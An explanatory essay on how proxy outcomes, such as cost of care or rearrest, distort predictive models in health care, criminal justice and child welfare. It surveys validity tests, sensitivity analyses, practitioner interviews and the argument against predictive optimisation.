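| Target outcome | Proxy outcome | What the error depends on | How people use the prediction | Can anyone observe the target? | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job performance | Supervisor's rating | The supervisor, and any bias that supervisors share | Hire the highest scorers | In part, by watching set tasks | A second measure of the same work |
| Medical need | Cost of care | Access to care, which differs by race | Offer the top 3% a care programme | In part, through laboratory results | A different label, such as chronic conditions |
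| Diabetes | Doctor's diagnosis | Insurance and severity | Offer a blood test above a set risk | Approximately, with a blood test | Training on blood tests, or correcting for missed cases |
| Reoffending | Rearrest | Type of crime and place | Inform decisions on release and sentencing | No | Sensitivity analysis |
| Reoffending, predicted partly from neighbourhood | Rearrest | Level of policing, which neighbourhood reveals | Inform decisions on release and sentencing | No | Leaving neighbourhood out, or modelling its effect on arrests |
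| Blocked heart artery | Test result, for about 3% of patients | The doctor's reasons for testing | Test patients above a set risk | Only in patients who get the test | Following up untested patients |
| Serious harm to a child | Foster care placement | Decisions by the agency and the courts | Give call screeners a score from 1 to 20 | Rarely | Hospital records, and separate estimates for each decision |

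The effect of the error on a model's ranking depends largely on whether the predictors contain information about that error. Disagreement between supervisors is mostly harmless to an employer who hires the top scorers, but poor access to care affects last year's bills and so changes how the model ranks patients. Recalibration can't correct that ranking, so the hospital has to change the label or the predictors.

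A small random sample can be used to estimate a proxy's error rate if someone can observe the target in it, which is possible for a clinic but not for a court. Suppose a clinic tests the blood of 1,500 uninsured people with a 20% risk of diabetes. About 300 will have it, and the proportion of those 300 without a diagnosis will estimate the share of cases doctors miss to within about five percentage points.

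Several flawed records can sometimes substitute for an accurate one. Suppose three records each show whether an event happened. The frequencies of the eight possible combinations of entries must add up to 100%, so the data provide seven independent numbers. The seven unknowns are the true rate of the event and each record's rates of false entries and missed events. Two records would provide only three numbers for five unknowns.

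This calculation works only if the errors in the records are independent. Arrests, charges and convictions would supply the seven numbers, but all three miss the crimes that police never hear about. Because the three records agree, the calculation would count those crimes as not having happened. *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026) develops a method of this kind for researchers who have three or more imperfect labels for each item, for instance from different language models. Language models trained on similar text may have similar errors, so their labels may not meet the independence condition either.

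The cases also differ in whether the decision changes the outcome. A blood test doesn't alter whether someone already has diabetes, but a visit from a caseworker can make a child safer. A judge wants to know what a defendant will do if released, and the records of released defendants at least describe that situation, although earlier judges chose who would be in them. Hotline screeners need to know what will happen to a child if nobody visits, but Allegheny trained its model on families that caseworkers had visited. A court could get more useful records by releasing a wider range of defendants, but investigating more families wouldn't help the county in the same way, because the records it lacks are of families left alone.

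### Testing for construct validity

A developer who can't observe the target can still check the measurement step indirectly, for example by looking for evidence of construct validity, including evidence that a score doesn't measure the wrong thing. Coston (2026) turns the latter check into a statistical test in *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms*. The analyst names an outcome that the model should not predict, such as race, and one or more acceptable proxies for the target. The model passes if it predicts the acceptable proxies better than it predicts the named outcome.

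Coston tried this on a model that uses test scores and college grades to predict whether law students' first-year grades will be above the median. The procedure first recalibrates the model's score separately for each outcome, so that it gives a probability of, for example, passing the bar exam or being white. It then calculates a penalty of −ln(p) for each student and outcome, where p is the probability that the recalibrated score gave to what was actually the case. In a comparison of first-year grades, overall grades, bar passage and gender, gender had the largest penalty for 45.7% of students, and the model passed. When race replaced gender, race had the smallest penalty for 91% of students, and the test could not establish that the model predicts success better than it predicts race. A version trained to hide race didn't pass either.

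The result for race partly reflects group sizes, because 93% of the people in the data are white. After recalibration, a score with no information about race would give everyone a 93% chance of being white, for an average penalty of 0.25. For an outcome that half the students have, a score with no information gets an average penalty of 0.69. Race could therefore look easy to predict even if the score were unrelated to it. The AUC doesn't depend on group sizes, but it is still concerning because it is higher for race (0.89) than for first-year grades (0.63).

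Coston tested whether COMPAS predicts rearrest better than it predicts being under 25 or being Black. The AUCs were 0.70 for rearrest, 0.69 for being under 25 and 0.68 for being Black. Neither difference was statistically significant, though the one for race came close (p = 0.0255 against a limit of 0.025). Coston treats such a result as inconclusive, since a larger sample might have changed it. People under 25 are a minority of the defendants, so group sizes may have affected that comparison too.

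Passing the test would have done little to settle the dispute over reoffending. It would have shown that COMPAS predicts rearrest better than it predicts race, but rearrest could still be a poor measure of crime. Each test of this kind rules out only one wrong interpretation, and someone must have thought of that interpretation beforehand.

### Comparing a model with several outcomes

Another check is to train a model on one proxy and see how well it predicts others. For child welfare, Guerdan and colleagues list confirmed allegations, acceptance for services, new reports, foster care placement and hospital stays as available proxies.

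When a model is checked against other outcomes, the source of those outcomes matters more than their number. Agency staff decide whether to confirm an allegation and whether to offer services, so a placement model that also predicts these decisions may only have learned how the agency treats certain families. Hospital stays are more informative because people outside the agency record them for other reasons. Similarly, blood pressure is a better check on the hospital's cost model than a second measure of spending.

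Checking a proxy against a second outcome can mislead in two ways. The two outcomes may agree because they share an error, as when bills and diagnoses both miss an illness because the patient can't get an appointment. They may also disagree when neither is wrong. A score for neglect needn't predict broken bones, and an investigation may have prevented the injury. A placebo outcome, such as childhood cancer in the Allegheny study, can reveal some links between scores and outcomes that have nothing to do with danger.

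### Sensitivity analysis and what it can overlook

The COMPAS analysis by Fogliato and colleagues showed how little error could overturn a finding, but not how much error there is.

A sensitivity analysis can also mislead if the analyst varies too few assumptions. In the hotline example, a visit would cut the risk from 30% to 10% for family A and leave it at 20% for family B. The record missed 70% of the harm in families that nobody visited, but the caseworker would still have gone to family A if the analyst had assumed 50% or 80%.

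Now suppose the record may miss different shares of harm in the two families, perhaps because a school nurse sees one of the children every day. If the analyst assumes 50% for family A and 80% for family B, the estimated risks without a visit are

Family A: (0.097 − 0.01) / (0.99 − 0.50) = 17.8%

Family B: (0.068 − 0.01) / (0.99 − 0.80) = 30.5%.

The visit now appears to reduce the risk by 7.8 percentage points for family A and 10.5 for family B, so the caseworker visits family B, even though family A would benefit more. An analyst who assumed the same missed share for every family, and varied only that share, would not have seen this reversal. In 2023, Guerdan and colleagues called for methods that examine several sources of bias together.

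### Simulated errors

Researchers can also create data in which they know the truth, or take real records and falsify some of them. Ceccon and colleagues falsified real records to compare the effects of biased labels and of too few members of a disadvantaged group in the training data. For each dataset, they measured the gap between the groups in the share of positive cases that a model finds.

In one experiment on detecting disease from chest X-rays, the gap between men and women was 1 percentage point with the original labels. Removing all women from the training data raised it to 6 points. Keeping the women but relabelling a fifth of their positive cases as negative raised it to 9 points, and relabelling all of those cases raised it to 48. In a dataset on income, relabelling a fifth of the high-earning women and removing all women each raised the gap from 8 points to 21.

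When a fifth of the positive labels were wrong, leaving the disadvantaged group out of the training data reduced the gap in six of eight comparisons. In five of those six, the reduction was smaller than the variation between runs, so the result is weak support for excluding any group. It is better evidence that collecting more records from a group won't help much if the records are wrong.

In the COMPAS data, by contrast, race is hard to predict from the other variables, and none of the false labels changed the gap between Black and white defendants by a statistically significant amount. But the researchers had to treat the recorded outcomes as correct before falsifying them, so this result is not evidence for or against bias already present in arrests.

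In every simulation, the researcher chooses how the errors arise, and often chooses a process that suits the method under test. The model of policing and arrests, for example, did well on simulated data generated from its own equations. Guerdan and colleagues warn that such tests can create false confidence when real errors arise differently. Failure under favourable conditions is good reason to reject a method, but success does not show that a particular hospital or court meets those conditions.

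### How data scientists choose an outcome

For *Measurement as Bricolage* (2025), Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues interviewed fifteen data scientists in late 2023, eight from education and seven from health care, to find out what developers do in practice. They mostly had to start from data that somebody else had already collected, whereas textbooks on measurement describe a researcher who defines a construct and then collects data to measure it. The anthropologist Claude Lévi-Strauss used "bricolage" to mean making do with the materials at hand.

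The data scientists tried out possible labels and judged each by five criteria: validity, predictive performance, simplicity, the resources it required and whether it would work in other places. If a label fell short, they changed it, for instance by choosing another outcome or combining several outcomes into one. Sometimes they borrowed a label from an earlier project. One data scientist suggested predicting whether applicants would have a college grade average above 3.0 because other admissions teams had done so.

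The practitioners were more flexible about validity than about accuracy. One required an AUC of 0.7 before going ahead with a project, but nobody could apply a similar cut-off to validity. A data scientist at a tutoring company accepted an imperfect measure of learning because more tests would have taken up pupils' time and little depended on the result. That seems sensible for a tutoring app but, as the data scientist recognised, it would be harder to defend for university admissions.

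Another participant's team built a program to score essays from 1 to 6 and evaluated it with the most common accuracy measure in the field. The model that did better on this measure never gave a 6. The flaw became obvious only when people used the model, and some students who refused to accept a lower score rewrote their essays dozens of times.

The interviews partly support Mussgnug's argument, discussed in *Measurement as Bricolage*, that machine learning researchers recast measurement problems as prediction problems. Researchers who estimate poverty from satellite images, for example, speak of "predicting poverty", although they want to know how poor a region is today. Their models predict the value of a particular poverty index, and the evaluation does not test whether that index measures poverty. If the index is wrong for some region, a model that comes closer to the true level of poverty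 will count as less accurate.

The data scientists relied heavily on predictive performance, as Mussgnug would expect. But they also worried about whether their labels measured what they were supposed to measure, though they usually didn't use the technical terms for this. The interviews covered fifteen people from the researchers' own professional networks, so they can't show how common either habit is. They do suggest that advice to define the construct first and then gather data won't help someone who has no budget for gathering it.

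### Experiments on people who use AI advice

Laboratory studies of how people use AI advice have mostly left out the problem. Guerdan and colleagues reviewed 72 such experiments in 2023, extending an earlier survey of the field. In 66 of them, the researchers treated the proxy as the target, gave the person and the model the same information, and assumed that the decision had no effect on the outcome. In one experiment, participants estimated the number of jellybeans in a picture, a task for which all three assumptions are reasonable. They are much less reasonable for a caseworker, who may have learned things from talking to a relative that the model doesn't have.

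Only one of the 72 experiments, a study of offensive online comments, dealt with measurement error, and none varied the effect of the decision on the outcome. Researchers therefore couldn't tell when people who override a model are right to distrust its label and when they just dislike taking advice from a machine. To separate the two, an experiment could compare models that predict their labels equally well but whose labels differ in how closely they match the participants' goal. The trial in Larimer County avoided part of the problem by counting children's injuries, but it varied who could consult the score, not what the score predicted.

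### Tools from 2026

Some newer tools make it easier to check a proxy before anyone relies on it. Meta's *proxymate* tests whether the sample with known outcomes represents the population, whether the proxy and target agree for individuals, whether they give the same averages, and whether their relationship holds in other settings. Meta describes six uses, and in two of them its teams rejected every proxy they considered.

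One of those two concerned scams on a messaging platform. Expert reviewers had checked about 42,000 accounts, but most came from a queue of accounts that looked suspicious. In that sample, 31.9% were scams. After the sample was reweighted to resemble all users, the estimated share was 3.0%, and the three candidate proxies caught only 17% to 32% of scams. Meta altered its figures slightly for confidentiality, and the reweighted estimate is uncertain because it depends on a few accounts with very large weights. Still, a team that had looked only at the queue would have thought its proxies were much better than they were. A researcher can overrate an ECG in much the same way by studying only patients whom doctors chose to test.

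Meta wanted to know whether changes to its products affected unpaid bills, which take at least 60 days to show up. A model's early forecast got the direction of the effect right in 23 of 27 comparisons. The team now uses the forecast to judge whether an effect is good or bad, but not how large it is. This kind of restriction would suit many proxies. A cost score, for instance, might be good enough for planning a hospital's budget but not for choosing patients.

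*proxymate* needs the true outcome for at least some people, so it suits unpaid bills better than medical need. For cases where experts have to supply the true outcome, *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (2026) offers a reporting checklist for clinical AI. Under the checklist, developers should state which event they treat as the moment a doctor recognised a disease (suspicion, assessment, treatment or an entry in the notes) and repeat the analysis with reasonable alternatives. Reviewers who judge past cases should see only what the records contained at the time, and developers should report how far the reviewers agreed. A developer who followed the checklist but relied only on the doctors who never coded a stroke would at least have had to disclose that.

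### Objections to measurement models

A measurement model addresses a known flaw in the data by making assumptions that can't be tested with that data. Its defenders can reply that using the proxy unchanged also requires an assumption, usually a less plausible one. An ordinary regression on diagnoses, for example, relies on the implausible assumption that doctors never miss diabetes.

The reply is fair, but it doesn't show that any explicit assumption is better than none. An analyst who overestimates the link between neighbourhood and crime can get worse forecasts than someone who guesses the average for everybody. Freedom to choose assumptions also makes it easier to reach a convenient answer. Coston warns against changing models or proxies repeatedly until a validity test gives the desired result, and the same warning applies to assumed error rates. Analysts can guard against this by publishing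 the range they consider plausible before they see how it affects the scores.

A measurement model is most useful when the decision stays the same across that range, as it does for the uninsured person in the diabetes example. For the two defendants from differently policed areas, which one ranks as more dangerous depends on a link between neighbourhood and crime that can't be determined from the records. The analysis is still useful to the court because it shows that the records don't justify treating one defendant as more dangerous than the other.

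A different objection is that there may be no single target to measure. Doctors, managers and patients can disagree about whether "need" means being ill, likely to get worse or likely to benefit from help. Tal (2023) argues in *Target specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic fairness in healthcare* that the outcome in the data often differs subtly from the one decision-makers have in mind, because they typically care about what would happen under a different decision. More accurate records of what did happen won't remove that difference.

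Statistics can't settle what a hospital ought to care about, but the hospital can find out how much the disagreement matters by training a model for each definition and comparing the resulting lists of patients. If the lists are nearly the same, it can leave the argument unresolved. In the cost study the lists differed, and replacing total cost with chronic conditions almost doubled the share of Black patients in the top group. Combining several outcomes into one label still requires somebody to decide how much each one counts.

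Some mismatches, however, involve no dispute about values. Coston describes a British government model meant to find fraudulent benefit claims. Its label was whether a claim contained an inaccuracy, which included honest mistakes. Hardly anyone thinks that an honest mistake on a form is fraud, whereas people may disagree about what counts as need.

### The case against predicting at all

Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023), in *Against Predictive Optimization*, go further and question whether institutions should use predictive optimisation, which they define as using machine learning to predict a person's future and making decisions about that person based on the prediction. From 387 reports, articles and web pages, they collected 47 possible examples and studied eight closely, including COMPAS, the Allegheny tool and a hiring system. They raised seven objections and found at least partial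 evidence for each in all eight cases.

One objection is that the label never quite matches the goal. Social scientists face this problem too, but they mostly study averages, where random errors cancel out. A defendant gets only one score, so the error in it doesn't cancel out. Other objections are that decision makers can't tell from a good prediction which action would help, that people change their behaviour to suit the score, and that they have no real way to contest it. Wang and colleagues conclude that these predictive systems are "presumptively illegitimate", meaning that developers should have to justify them before critics have to prove harm.

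In one thought experiment, a state replaces the minimum driving age with a risk score. Accidents are rare, so the developers train the model on speeding violations. Teenagers from poor neighbourhoods fail more often, families can't plan when a child will be able to drive, and the promised gain in safety mostly disappears. Several of these problems would remain even if the label had no measurement error.

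Defenders of prediction can answer that the alternatives have the same measurement problem. Supervisors, doctors and call screeners also act on flawed ideas of performance, illness and danger, and they seldom write them down. Wang and colleagues themselves describe human judgment as noisy, costly and biased, and fixed rules as crude. Liu and colleagues therefore recommend comparing a model with what the institution would do without it. For housing vouchers, that might be a list of priority groups reflecting local ties, health and old ideas about who deserves help. All four people who wrote *Against Predictive Optimization* also co-wrote Liu and colleagues' later paper.

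The record of such systems is mixed. Liu and colleagues cite a six-year randomised trial at Georgia State University in which an advising scheme that used student data raised graduation rates by 7 percentage points. The trial tested the whole scheme, including the advisers, so it's unclear how much the predictions contributed. A study of Wisconsin's system for predicting which pupils would drop out suggested little or no benefit. Both studies estimated the benefit to students rather than how accurately a model predicted its label, so they are more relevant to the objection than another AUC would be.

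The objection is also weaker in some of the seven cases than in others. A model that detects undiagnosed diabetes estimates a person's present condition, so it falls outside the definition, and the worst result of a false alarm is an unnecessary blood test. Wang and colleagues accept that the need for justification grows with the severity of the decision and shrinks when people have other options, as when a job applicant can try another firm. The demand that developers justify themselves seems strongest for pretrial detention, because a defendant can't choose another judge and nobody can verify the label on which the score depends.

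Wang and colleagues suggest partial lotteries as one alternative when a resource is scarce. A hospital could set a minimum level of illness for its care programme and draw names from the patients who reach it. It would still need a reasonable measure of illness to set the minimum, but small errors in the scores would no longer determine who gets a nurse. The hospital could also compare the patients who won places with those who didn't to learn how much the programme helps, which cost and diagnoses don't measure.
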